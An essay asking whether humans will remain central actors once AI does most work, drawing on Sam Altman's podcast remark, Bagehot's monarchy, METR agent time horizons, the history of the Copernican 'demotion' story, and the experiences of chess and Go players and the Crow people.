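# Will humans remain the central actors when AI does most of the work?

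## What would it mean for humans to stay the central actors?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already write software, draft legal work and help to run research, and some of their developers expect machines to take over most of the work people are now paid to do. Whether humans would remain the central actors if that happened depends partly on how capable the machines become and partly on what "central" means. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a hopeful answer in July 2025 that mixes several meanings of the word.

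### Altman's remark

In episode *#599* of his podcast This Past Weekend (2025), the comedian Theo Von told Altman that people get purpose from work and from the idea that they are the ones advancing humanity, with "some control over our own destiny". Von thought this sense of purpose would start to disappear if AI kept advancing so quickly. Altman said he worries about this a lot. He said people had the same worry at every big technological revolution, but this time feels different because intelligence and creativity are so close to how people value themselves. He took some comfort from software developers, because AI has already changed their jobs a great deal and he had not heard any of them say the work had lost its meaning.

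He then said that all of history suggests "we find a way to put ourselves at the center of the story". People used to think that the Earth was the centre of the solar system. They learned that the sun was, and later that they lived on a speck in a very large universe, yet they "still manage to feel a lot of main character energy". So he expects people to keep feeling like the main characters "in our own telling of the story", even when AI does what humans used to do. He added that "in an important sense, we will be".

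Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, summed this up as a prediction that humans will stay the main characters in their own stories, but left out the last and boldest part. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, noticed that neither man took up the possibility that AI might reduce humans to supporting characters. Von came close, since his question was partly about control, but Altman's reply was mostly about how people would feel.

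### Four meanings of "central"

A group's *productive role* is what its members do that output depends on, measured by how much output would disappear if they stopped. A bus strike, for example, shows how much transport depends on bus drivers. *Human agency* is the capacity of people, singly or together, to set aims and change what happens. Voters exercise it when they remove a government, and a patient does when refusing an operation. Someone has *moral standing* if their interests count in decisions, whoever makes them. *Narrative centrality* is being the one the story is about, in one's own telling.

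People can be central because they do the work, make the decisions, have their interests taken into account, or are the main character of a story, and they are often central in some of these ways but not others. A newborn baby does no work and makes no decisions, yet its parents arrange their lives around its interests. Enslaved workers on a sugar plantation produced nearly everything it sold, but the planters made the decisions and gave the workers' interests almost no weight. The planter and the worker could each be the main character in his own account of his life.

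Altman's argument from history supports, at most, a claim about narrative centrality. Even if the history of astronomy went just as he tells it, learning that the Earth goes round the sun did not change people's productive role, agency or standing. Farmers still grew the food, governments still made the laws, and nobody's interests counted for less. People went on feeling important afterwards, but that doesn't show what would happen if their role, agency or standing did change. AI that does most of the work would, by definition, change at least their productive role.

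His argument also weakens the feeling of being central as evidence that people still have influence. If people manage to feel central whatever happens, they would feel that way even after losing all influence, so they couldn't use the feeling to tell whether they still had any.

Altman may have had more than this in mind when he spoke of "an important sense". In the same answer, he said that if people ask AI to find a cure for cancer, a person can still do valuable things, such as asking the questions and helping to guide the process. That is a claim about productive role and agency. It is also a forecast of how people and machines will divide the work, and the astronomy does not support it. He also said he would not want to watch two AIs have a conversation like his with Von, because people care about the real person behind the words. That seems plausible, and it would keep some performers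 and podcasters in work, but an audience's interest in other people does not give the audience any say over its own future. Altman had said a few minutes earlier that people need to feel they have a voice in governing the future, and that a monthly payment would not be enough.

### The monarch and the company owner

The British monarch is a useful case because the four meanings give such different results. In the essays that make up *The English Constitution* (1865–67), the journalist Walter Bagehot divided old constitutions into "dignified" parts, which "excite and preserve the reverence of the population", and "efficient" parts, by which the constitution "in fact, works and rules". The Queen headed the dignified part and the prime minister headed the efficient part. The cabinet did the real work of ruling, and Bagehot described it as a board of control that the legislature chooses from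 people it trusts.

In productive terms, then, the monarch does little of the governing, and ministers and officials could carry on if she stopped. But Bagehot would have objected to calling her useless, because he thought the dignified parts of government win the loyalty that the efficient parts use: "They raise the army, though they do not win the battle." A person can have a productive role just by being revered, but the role is narrow and lasts only while others revere them.

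The monarch has less agency than the ceremony implies. Bagehot noted that in theory only the sovereign could dissolve Parliament, but in practice the cabinet decided, apart from a few doubtful cases. He allowed that the Queen occasionally had a real choice of prime minister, when no single leader stood out. But the monarch does have moral standing. The state houses the monarch and pays for the household, and officials take trouble over the monarch's safety and comfort. Few people have ever had more narrative centrality, since ministers govern in the monarch's name and the whole coronation ceremony centers on the monarch.

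The Crown's loss of power also bears on Altman's remark. By Bagehot's account, a century before he wrote, the Crown no longer chose the policy but still chose the ministers. By the 1860s Parliament usually chose the prime minister too. People still called ministers the Queen's servants, which Bagehot considered a fiction in any political sense. He thought this was normal in old institutions, where each generation describes what it sees in words that were true for its parents. For the same reason, people who had handed most decisions to machines might, without lying, keep saying they were in charge.

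The comparison with a monarch makes Altman's prediction look stronger than it is in one respect. Millions of other people also see the monarch as the central figure, and their attachment helps sustain the monarchy. Altman predicted only that humans would be the main characters in the stories they tell about themselves. AI systems, or whoever directs them, would not have to share that view or act on it.

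In a second case, a woman owns a freight company, and AI agents do all of its work. An AI agent takes actions on someone's behalf, while an ordinary chatbot only answers. Harvey's examples are booking reservations, doing research and making purchases. An agent consists of a language model, the kind of program that ChatGPT runs on, and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop, one step after another, up to a limit on time and the amount of text. The freight company's agents find customers, plan routes and keep the books. The owner reads a report on Fridays and can dismiss any or all of the agents.

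Her productive role is close to nothing, since the company would run just as well if she took a month's holiday. Her agency over it is large, because the agents will stop carrying coal if she tells them to. Her interests count because she owns the profits and can replace a system that neglects her, so she depends less on other people's goodwill than the monarch does. Yet she may not feel central at all, since customers have never heard of her and the business runs without her on most days. The monarch feels central but lacks her power, so neither the feeling nor the power can substitute for the other.

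This assumes that she can dismiss the agents in practice. If nobody else knows how to run the routes, and a week's interruption would send every customer to a competitor, she has the legal right to dismiss them but can hardly use it. She would still sign the accounts and draw the profits, but her position would be much closer to the monarch's.

The people who used to work at the company are in neither position. They lost their productive role, and with it the bargaining power that came from being able to refuse to work. If every firm looked like this one, humans would still control the economy, but only in the sense that some humans would. Anyone who claims that humans will remain central needs to say how many humans they mean.

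### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Real agents are some way from running the freight company. The most widely shared measure of how far they have come is from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It expresses what an agent can do as a length of task, counted in the time that a skilled person needs for it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve gives the agent's chance of success as

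1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Ramez Naam, who criticizes how people use the chart, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview managed tasks of about four hours at the stricter standard of success four times in five.

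METR has since added harder tasks. It published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some AI abilities are still growing exponentially. The models' judgment lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

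A 16-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't cover all 16-hour jobs. METR points out that its tasks are mostly technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human testers resemble new hires more than staff who know the project.

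The time horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The trend looks more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried different ways of handling the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

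Agents do less well on ordinary work than on METR's tests. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam calculates from figures like these that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in their favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates for current models on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. Even if experts are ten times faster, a gap of three or four times remains.

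The newest models have not closed the gap. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claim that it beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

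OpenAI's November report also describes humans as "still central to AI development". In context, this mainly refers to their productive role, meaning that the research would suffer badly without them. METR's investigation of Anthropic, summarised in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), also touches on agency. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, though that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Human researchers remained in control of the process, and most of the gain came from using AI as an assistant. Such an assistant can make its user more necessary, since the extra output stops when the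 user does. Agents that complete projects alone would make people less necessary, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

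## Did past scientific discoveries lower humanity's place?

Writings from the time suggest that removing the Earth from the centre of the universe humbled few of the people who first argued about it, and that later writers were mostly responsible for describing it as a humiliation. People often tell the history of science as a series of such humiliations, in which astronomers displaced the Earth, biologists put humans among the animals, and each discovery lowered humanity's place. Altman took comfort from the astronomical discovery because people came through it with their self-regard intact, but this is only reassuring if the discovery had threatened their self-regard.

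### Freud's three blows, and a fourth

The best-known version of the story comes from Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1917) argued that so many people disliked his theory for emotional rather than intellectual reasons. In his account, infants at first direct all their love at themselves, and some of this self-love, which he called narcissism, survives in every adult. He then argued that scientific research had badly wounded humanity's self-love three times.

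Freud called astronomy's effect on human pride the cosmological blow. People could not feel the Earth move, and wherever they looked they found themselves in the middle of a circle, so they assumed that the Earth stood still at the centre. They took the Earth's central position as "a visible mark of its dominance in the universe". Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the sun, but he thought the blow fell only when people generally accepted the idea. He connected that acceptance with the work of Copernicus in the sixteenth century.

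Darwin and his colleagues dealt the biological blow by showing that humans descend from animals. Until then, people had denied that animals could reason and had claimed an immortal soul and divine descent for themselves. Psychoanalysis dealt the psychological blow, which Freud considered the most painful. He argued that much of what happens in a mind is unconscious and that the conscious self gets only incomplete and unreliable information about it, so the self is "not master in its own house". He compared the self to an absolute ruler who relies on what his highest officials tell him and never goes down to hear the people.

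This history suited Freud because it placed his theory beside those of Copernicus and Darwin and let him treat people's rejection of his theory as a sign of hurt pride. He may still have been right, but he quoted nobody who had felt humbled by Copernicus, and a claim about what people felt needs some testimony from them.

Other writers have added machines to the list. In 1967, Bruce Mazlish argued that Copernicus, Darwin and Freud had each removed a supposed break in nature (Hong 2004, *Man and Machine in the 1960s*). Copernicus joined the Earth to the rest of the universe, Darwin joined humans to the other animals, and Freud joined the conscious mind to the unconscious. Mazlish called the remaining break, between humans and machines, the "fourth discontinuity". He expected it to disappear soon, once people recognised how much they had in common with their machines. He later turned the argument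 into a book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*, which a Kirkus reviewer found provocative but unconvincing. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has since written of a "fourth revolution", in which Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, follows Freud.

Anyone who adds AI to a list of discoveries that lowered humanity's place assumes that the earlier discoveries did so. Historians have examined the case of Copernicus most closely, and it doesn't support that assumption.

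### Why the centre was the lowest place

The story depends on treating two views as one. Geocentrism is the view that the Earth lies at the centre of the universe, and anthropocentrism is the view that humans are the most important beings or the purpose of the world. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, illustrates the difference with a proud Londoner who showed him Piccadilly Circus and told him it was the centre of the universe. The man was talking about importance, not location. According to Danielson, most educated people before Copernicus believed that the Earth was in the middle but didn't think the middle was a good place to be, for reasons that came from Aristotle's physics.

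Aristotle thought that a stone falls because the centre of the universe "exerts a certain influence" on heavy things, whereas we now say that the mass of the Earth attracts it. In his theory, the centre would draw heavy things whatever was there. If someone moved the whole Earth to where the moon is, a stone dropped from it would fall back to the centre of the universe. Earth was the heaviest of the four elements, followed by water, air and fire, so earthy matter sank and collected around the centre. The Earth's central position was therefore a result of its weight and not a mark of honour.

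Stoffel (2022), in *A Persistent Myth*, a dialogue between a professor and a student, explains why the centre of a spherical cosmos is its bottom. People had always thought of the sky as up and the ground as down. Once astronomers pictured the sky as a sphere with the Earth inside it, up meant towards the sphere, in every direction. The bottom was therefore the centre, the point farthest from the whole of the sphere, because a step away from it in any direction is a step towards the sky. The centre is also a more definite bottom than a flat world has. One can always ask what lies below a flat Earth, but a traveller who went past the centre of a sphere would start to climb.

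In this picture, higher things were worth more. The heavens were eternal and unchanging, and motion and influence passed inwards from the outermost sphere, while things near the centre changed and decayed. Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher, compared the universe to an animal's body but noted that their centres differed. An animal's heart sits in the middle, where the other organs protect it, and the parts farthest from it matter least. In the universe, he wrote, the parts nearest the centre are the darkest, most solid and most inert, because they are farthest from the noble outer sphere. He also warned readers against thinking that the spheres and the angels existed for their sake.

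Danielson found the same low opinion of the centre in Muslim and Christian writers. The geographer al-Biruni called it "in reality the lowest part", and Thomas Aquinas described the Earth as the "most material and coarsest" of all bodies. Dante followed this physics in the *Divine Comedy*. He put hell inside the Earth and Satan at the exact centre of the universe, stuck in ice because the element of fire belonged higher up.

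Renaissance writers, whom people now associate with a grander view of humanity, also described the Earth as a lowly place. Giovanni Pico called it "the excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world" in a 1486 speech later known as the *Oration on the Dignity of Man*. He could still praise human dignity because he did not base it on where humans live. Michel de Montaigne, writing a quarter of a century after Copernicus published, still placed humanity in "the dirt and filth of the world", as far as possible from the heavens.

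These are selected quotations from philosophers, theologians and poets, so they don't show what ordinary people thought about the sky. Danielson reports an exception that the French historian Rémi Brague found. Saadia Gaon, a Jewish theologian who died in 942, inferred from the Earth's central position that humans were central in importance. Brague knew of no other major medieval figure who did so. If the inference had been as natural as Freud supposed, more examples should be easy to find.

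### The comfort of a motionless Earth

The corrected history, though, doesn't explain why medieval thinkers, who believed they lived at the bottom of the universe, ranked humans above the stars and only a little below purely spiritual beings. Some historians attribute this to the Christian doctrine that God made humans in his own image and became human himself. Stoffel accepts that explanation but thinks the astronomy also gave people a reason to feel important, because it held that the Earth stood still and everything else went round it.

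In the geocentric cosmos, the Earth's rest was a privilege in a way that its central location was not. The perfect heavenly bodies did all the moving, and the Earth benefited while staying still. Many geocentrists concluded that the heavens served the Earth and that humans were therefore the purpose of the cosmos. Stoffel argues that both sides in the dispute over Copernicus judged humanity's value mainly by whether the Earth was at rest, and that they became seriously interested in its central location only later, when they had largely lost it. He quotes none of these geocentrists in the dialogue, so his claim has less visible support than Danielson's. If he is right, Copernicus did take a privilege from humanity, but it was the Earth's rest rather than its central location.

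### How the Copernicans saw the change

If the centre of the universe was its lowest place, Copernicus raised the Earth's status by moving it away from there. He didn't think he had shown that humans were unimportant. In the letter to Pope Paul III at the front of his book, he complained that philosophers could not agree about the motions of a universe that God had "framed for our sake". Maimonides had earlier warned people against believing that the universe was made for them, even though he put the Earth at its centre.

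Copernicus's system raised the earth out of the centre, which had been seen as the lowest place, and put the sun there. Nicholas Schönberg wrote to Copernicus in 1536 to encourage him to share his ideas, and summarised them as giving the sun the "lowest, and thus the central" place. Copernicus's book instead compares the sun at the centre to a lamp in the middle of a temple and a ruler on a royal throne. Danielson suspects that Copernicus was making up for the sun's apparent fall, and that his imagery was so successful that later readers forgot anyone had ever despised the centre, though this would be hard to prove.

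Galileo was more direct. In 1610 he argued that the Earth lights up the moon just as the moon lights up the Earth, and he treated the two bodies as equals. He opposed people who excluded the Earth from "the dance of the stars", and he denied that it was "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". More than twenty years later, a character who speaks for him in his *Dialogue* says that the Copernicans want to "ennoble and perfect" the Earth by placing it in heaven.

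Johannes Kepler, the astronomer who worked out the shapes of the planets' orbits, saw the Earth's motion as an advantage. He reasoned that God had made humans to contemplate the world and had given them eyes, so they could not sit still in the centre and needed the Earth's yearly voyage to make their observations. He also gave the Earth a new middle position, between Mars, Jupiter and Saturn outside its orbit and Venus, Mercury and the sun inside it. He felt sorry for the inhabitants he imagined on Jupiter, and supposed that God had given them four moons as a consolation.

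The Copernicans were promoting their system, so it would be naive to take their statements about the Earth's place as a plain report of their feelings. Stoffel points out that Galileo knew the centre of the old system was considered a low place and used this to make his opponents' system look bad. But the tactic only makes sense if his readers also saw the centre as low, because moving the Earth out of a place of honour would not have won them over.

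Some people at the time probably did feel a loss. Stoffel argues that historians who correct the demotion story overlook how long the old and new ways of valuing the centre coexisted. A reader who still thought of the centre as the bottom would wonder why the humble Earth had been promoted and the sun demoted. Another reader, who had learned to think of the centre as a source of light and power, might be sorry that the Earth no longer had it. John Donne complained in 1611 that all coherence was gone, and Blaise Pascal later wrote that the silence of infinite space frightened him. Danielson reads such passages as bewilderment rather than hurt pride, and attributes much of the fear to the ideas that the universe might be infinite and contain other inhabited worlds. People can also miss a place they never thought grand, as an acquaintance of Danielson's did when he wept on leaving a basement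 flat where his family had been happy, although the new house was bigger.

### When the demotion story arose

In 1640 John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus, was still answering opponents who said that the Earth must lie at the centre because it was vile and the centre was the worst place. Within about fifteen years, Danielson finds, some writers had begun to connect geocentrism with human vanity. Cyrano de Bergerac, for example, attacked "the insufferable pride of humans". The most influential version appeared in Bernard de Fontenelle's popular 1686 dialogue on astronomy. A lady complains that Copernicus had no great kindness for the Earth, and her companion answers that he is very pleased with Copernicus for having "humbled the vanity of mankind", which had seized the best position in the universe. A century or so later Goethe wrote, as if it were common knowledge, that the Earth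 had been obliged to give up the "colossal privilege" of being the centre.

Danielson admits that he cannot say exactly when the story began, or why. In Stoffel's explanation, supporters of the new astronomy had come to think of the centre as the place from which light and force spread outwards by the second half of the seventeenth century. They had forgotten, or never learned, that earlier astronomers thought of it as the bottom, so they assumed that people had always honoured it. Everyday life encouraged the mistake, because everyone in a lecture theatre looks at the teacher in the middle. Stoffel dates the story's modern form to between 1835 and 1925, under the influence of Darwinism and psychoanalysis, among other things. Freud was therefore repeating a story more than two hundred years old and helping to give it its modern form.

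### From dignity of position to dignity of intellect

Historians have tried since the 1930s, without much success, to correct the story that Copernicus lowered humanity's place. The astronomer Carl Sagan listed Copernicus's discovery among the "Great Demotions", and Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, wrote that Copernicus had dethroned the Earth. Stoffel argues that people enjoy this false story, even though it insults them, because the insult comes with a larger compliment.

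As the story goes, the ancients were proud of a position they had been given rather than earned, and it turned out to be an illusion. The moderns lost it through their own efforts, by working out the truth against the evidence of their senses, and they were brave enough to accept it. Their dignity now came from courage and intelligence instead of from where they lived. This exchange makes the humiliation worth retelling, because a greater loss makes the people who faced it more impressive. Danielson had reached a similar view and put it as a boast: "We're truly very special because we've shown that we're not so special."

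Neither historian can prove a motive shared by millions of people over three centuries, and the story is also short and easy to remember, as Stoffel's student remarks. Both men also have their own commitments. Danielson wants to keep open the question of whether humans have a special purpose in the universe, and he thinks the demotion story helps people avoid it. Still, their account explains why Fontenelle's character, and so many scientists after him, were so pleased about Copernicus's discovery. Their pleasure is hard to explain if the discovery simply wounded human self-love, as Freud claimed.

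The exchange also left human dignity resting largely on intelligence. After Copernicus and Darwin, people could console themselves that such discoveries took remarkable minds. That consolation will be harder to find if machines come to make the discoveries. People might take pride in having built the machines, as they do in having built telescopes, but that pride would also fade as AI systems took over more of the building. People could still admire their own courage in facing an unwelcome truth about their minds, and Mazlish was in effect inviting them to do so.

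Something like this happened on a small scale in the 1960s, when computers first seemed to think. For centuries, many Western thinkers had followed René Descartes in believing that reason set humans apart. According to Hong, they accepted that animals could feel but not that they could think. Then the computer scientist Herbert Simon announced that man had "ceased to be the species uniquely capable of complex, intelligent manipulation" of his surroundings, and some writers began to define humanity by feeling instead of thinking. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov said that a computer could not equal the human brain in its feelings. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski thought that a machine could learn not to repeat an action because it had hit someone, since it could calculate the blow from physical laws, but that only a human could decide not to repeat an action because it had embarrassed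 someone.

It was strange to base human uniqueness on feeling, since Descartes's followers had been willing to accept that animals had feelings too. Feeling was not a secure distinction between humans and machines either. In 1970 Manfred Clynes, who had helped coin the word "cyborg", proposed a human-machine hybrid for space travel that would include a mechanism for producing artificial emotions. Not everyone embraced feeling. Military strategists such as Herman Kahn and Robert McNamara still wanted calculation to govern decisions about nuclear war and regarded emotion as a danger.

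### Darwin's colleague looks for the centre

Freud had a stronger case with Darwin than with Copernicus, because many people really had believed that a gulf separated them from the animals. But Alfred Russel Wallace, who understood natural selection well enough to have discovered it independently of Darwin, still gave humanity a special place. In *Man's Place in the Universe* (1903), he argued that the sun lay near the centre of the whole system of stars, that the Earth was probably the only home of intelligent life, and that the universe might exist in order to produce it.

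Maimonides had considered the centre of the universe its darkest and least noble position, but by 1903 it had become an honour, and Wallace claimed it for humanity. Astronomers later found that the sun lies far from the middle of the galaxy, but Stoffel notes that people kept looking for signs of humanity's importance. Some said instead that the galaxy was at the centre of the universe. Others gave up on location and looked for such signs in time or in complexity.

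One man's book cannot show how most people reacted to the news about their ancestors, but it does support part of what Altman said. Wallace accepted a theory that seemed to lower humanity's place, then found a way to put humans back in the centre. He could do this despite being wrong about the sun's position because nothing practical depended on it.

The psychological blow comes closest to a loss of human agency, because it concerns who is in control. But Freud claimed to have discovered a limit that had always existed. Learning that unconscious wishes shaped her choices did not change how much control a patient had over them, though Freud hoped that she would soon have more. A clerk whose employer gives his work to a machine can do less than he could before, regardless of what he believes about himself.

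The discoveries of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud changed what people believed about their place in the world, and they show that such beliefs are easy to repair. In the astronomical case, which Altman relied on, people later congratulated themselves on living without an honour they had not lost. Copernicus's discovery also took no jobs or decisions away from people.

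## What have people done when they lost a role they lived by?

Professional chess and Go players are no longer the strongest players, yet they still play for large audiences. The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, had organised their lives around warfare and the buffalo hunt. They lost both, and one of their chiefs later said that nothing had happened since. These cases are better tests of Altman's claim than the history of astronomy, because these people lost something they did as well as something they believed. Mathematicians and biologists may be at the start of a similar loss.

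### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½. Kasparov then looked for a role alongside computers. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3, and he thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

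For some years, people and computers together could play chess better than either alone. In 2005 two American amateurs working with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. In his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse method. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped people would stay useful as partners after machines overtook them.

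The partnership between people and chess programs didn't last, because the programs improved until a person who overruled one was more likely to make the move worse than better. Correspondence chess, in which players have days to think, still allows computer help, and nearly all games between its leading players now end in draws. The human partner can choose which lines the program analyzes for longer, but the choice rarely changes the result.

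Chess became more popular. Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, after a pandemic and a hit television drama about a chess player had brought in many beginners. Ordinary tournaments forbid players to consult computers during a game, so people still have to choose the moves themselves. Chess players have lost nearly all of their productive role if the product is good moves, since a phone finds better ones, but they have kept it if the product is a contest between two people.

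### Why Lee Sedol stopped playing Go

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. After the third loss, Lee said he had felt powerless, but he told reporters that it was "Lee Sedol's defeat" and "not the defeat of human beings" (GBH, 2016).

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36, having realised that even the best human player would still rank below "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). AI was not his only reason. Gizmodo reported that he was also suing the Korea Baduk Association, which regulates professional Go, over membership fees. But he kept returning to AI in later interviews, and in 2024 he said that losing to it had meant "my entire world was collapsing" (The Decoder, *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*).

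Lee Sedol's fullest explanation is more about discovery than rank. He told the Korean reporter 연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수*, that he had expected to advance the technique of Go, show other players the way forward and inspire people. Once players had to understand and follow AI, he could no longer show anyone the way, and being a professional lost its meaning for him. *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026) quotes him as saying that he learned Go as an art, but "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". That article shares interviews with an MIT Technology Review article by Michelle Kim.

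Altman's prediction holds for Lee, who turned his defeat into a story with himself at its centre, though this did not give him back his reason for playing. In the 2026 interview he laughed and said he was, in a way, the first person to lose his job in the AI era. He also said he would certainly play AlphaGo again, because it was an honour to be the first to face it. He has since written books, designed board games and taught at a university, and he says he is still looking for his main occupation.

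### How professional Go changed

Most professionals stayed, and they got better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, as the judge. For each position, KataGo chose its own best move, and the researchers compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the player had made. They scored each human move as

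100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move).

For example, if KataGo's move gave a 54% chance of winning and the player's gave 51%, the player's move scored 97%. Scores barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen before in their records. After 2016–17, players made these new moves earlier in the game. Before AI, new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new moves by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

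Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Quality also rose after move 20, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Adding 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the historical record hardly changed the trend in novelty. However, the study compares play before and after AI, and leaves open whether AI improved decisions by making players more adventurous.

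Some players experience the same change as a loss of variety. Griffin reports that many professionals say the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what AI suggests, and the Chinese champion Ke Jie has called the repeated openings painful to watch. Both findings can be true because a player can abandon an old human opening early by adopting one that a program found. AI also gave some players more confidence. Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, had thought the leading male players were invincible until she checked their games with AI and saw how often they made mistakes.

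In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the AI KataGo by two games to one. He had a two-stone handicap, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Before the match he had called beating AI on even terms "currently impossible", International Business Times reported in *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Still, many experts had expected him to win one game at most, and the commentator Park Jung-sang told The Korea Times, in *Humans strike back* (2026), that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with three stones.

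In an interview that Griffin includes, Park also says that games between two programs are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. People still watch Shin Jin-seo, who says he can play Go that "tells a story that only a human can". His interests matter as much as they did before AlphaGo, and he still decides what to play, though he studies a program's suggestions for most of his waking hours before a match. Programs now do most of the work of finding out how Go should be played, which was the part of the role that Lee valued most.

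### The Crow after the buffalo

Plenty Coups, born around 1848, was a Crow war leader and later the chief who dealt with the United States government. Near the end of his life he told his story to Frank Linderman, a Montana writer, who published it in 1930. He talked freely about hunts and raids but would not talk about life after the buffalo disappeared in the early 1880s. He said that when the buffalo went away, "the hearts of my people fell to the ground", that they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened".

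By most people's standards, a great deal happened to Plenty Coups. He farmed, kept a store and travelled to Washington many times to defend Crow land. In 1921 he represented Native Americans at the burial of the Unknown Soldier. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear asks what Plenty Coups could have meant by "nothing happened" if he meant it literally.

In Lear's account, a Crow man earned honour by "counting coup", for instance by touching an armed enemy with a stick before trying to harm him. A warrior who planted his coup-stick in the ground during a battle was declaring that he would not retreat from that spot. Hunting and war also gave everyday tasks much of their point, so cooking a meal helped a family prepare for the hunt or the next fight. When the government confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped warfare between tribes, a man could still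 hit a Sioux with a stick, but this would no longer be counting coup. People still cooked, but only to survive. On Lear's reading, nothing happened because nothing could count as an event in the terms the Crow had used to understand their lives. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

The Crow's loss was more serious than Lee's. Lee gave up one role in a society that offered him others, and everyone understood what he had lost. If Lear is right, the Crow lost the ideas that had let them be the main characters of any story. Altman assumes there will be a story for people to put themselves at the centre of.

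The Crow found another way to live, and Lear traces it partly to a dream. At about nine years old, Plenty Coups dreamed that the buffalo vanished and strange spotted animals took their place. A storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except the one where a chickadee lived. The chickadee listens to others and learns from their successes and mistakes. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the country and that the Crow would survive if they learned to listen like the chickadee. The Crow sided with the United States against the Sioux and Cheyenne, who were already their enemies, and Plenty Coups later urged young people to get the white man's education.

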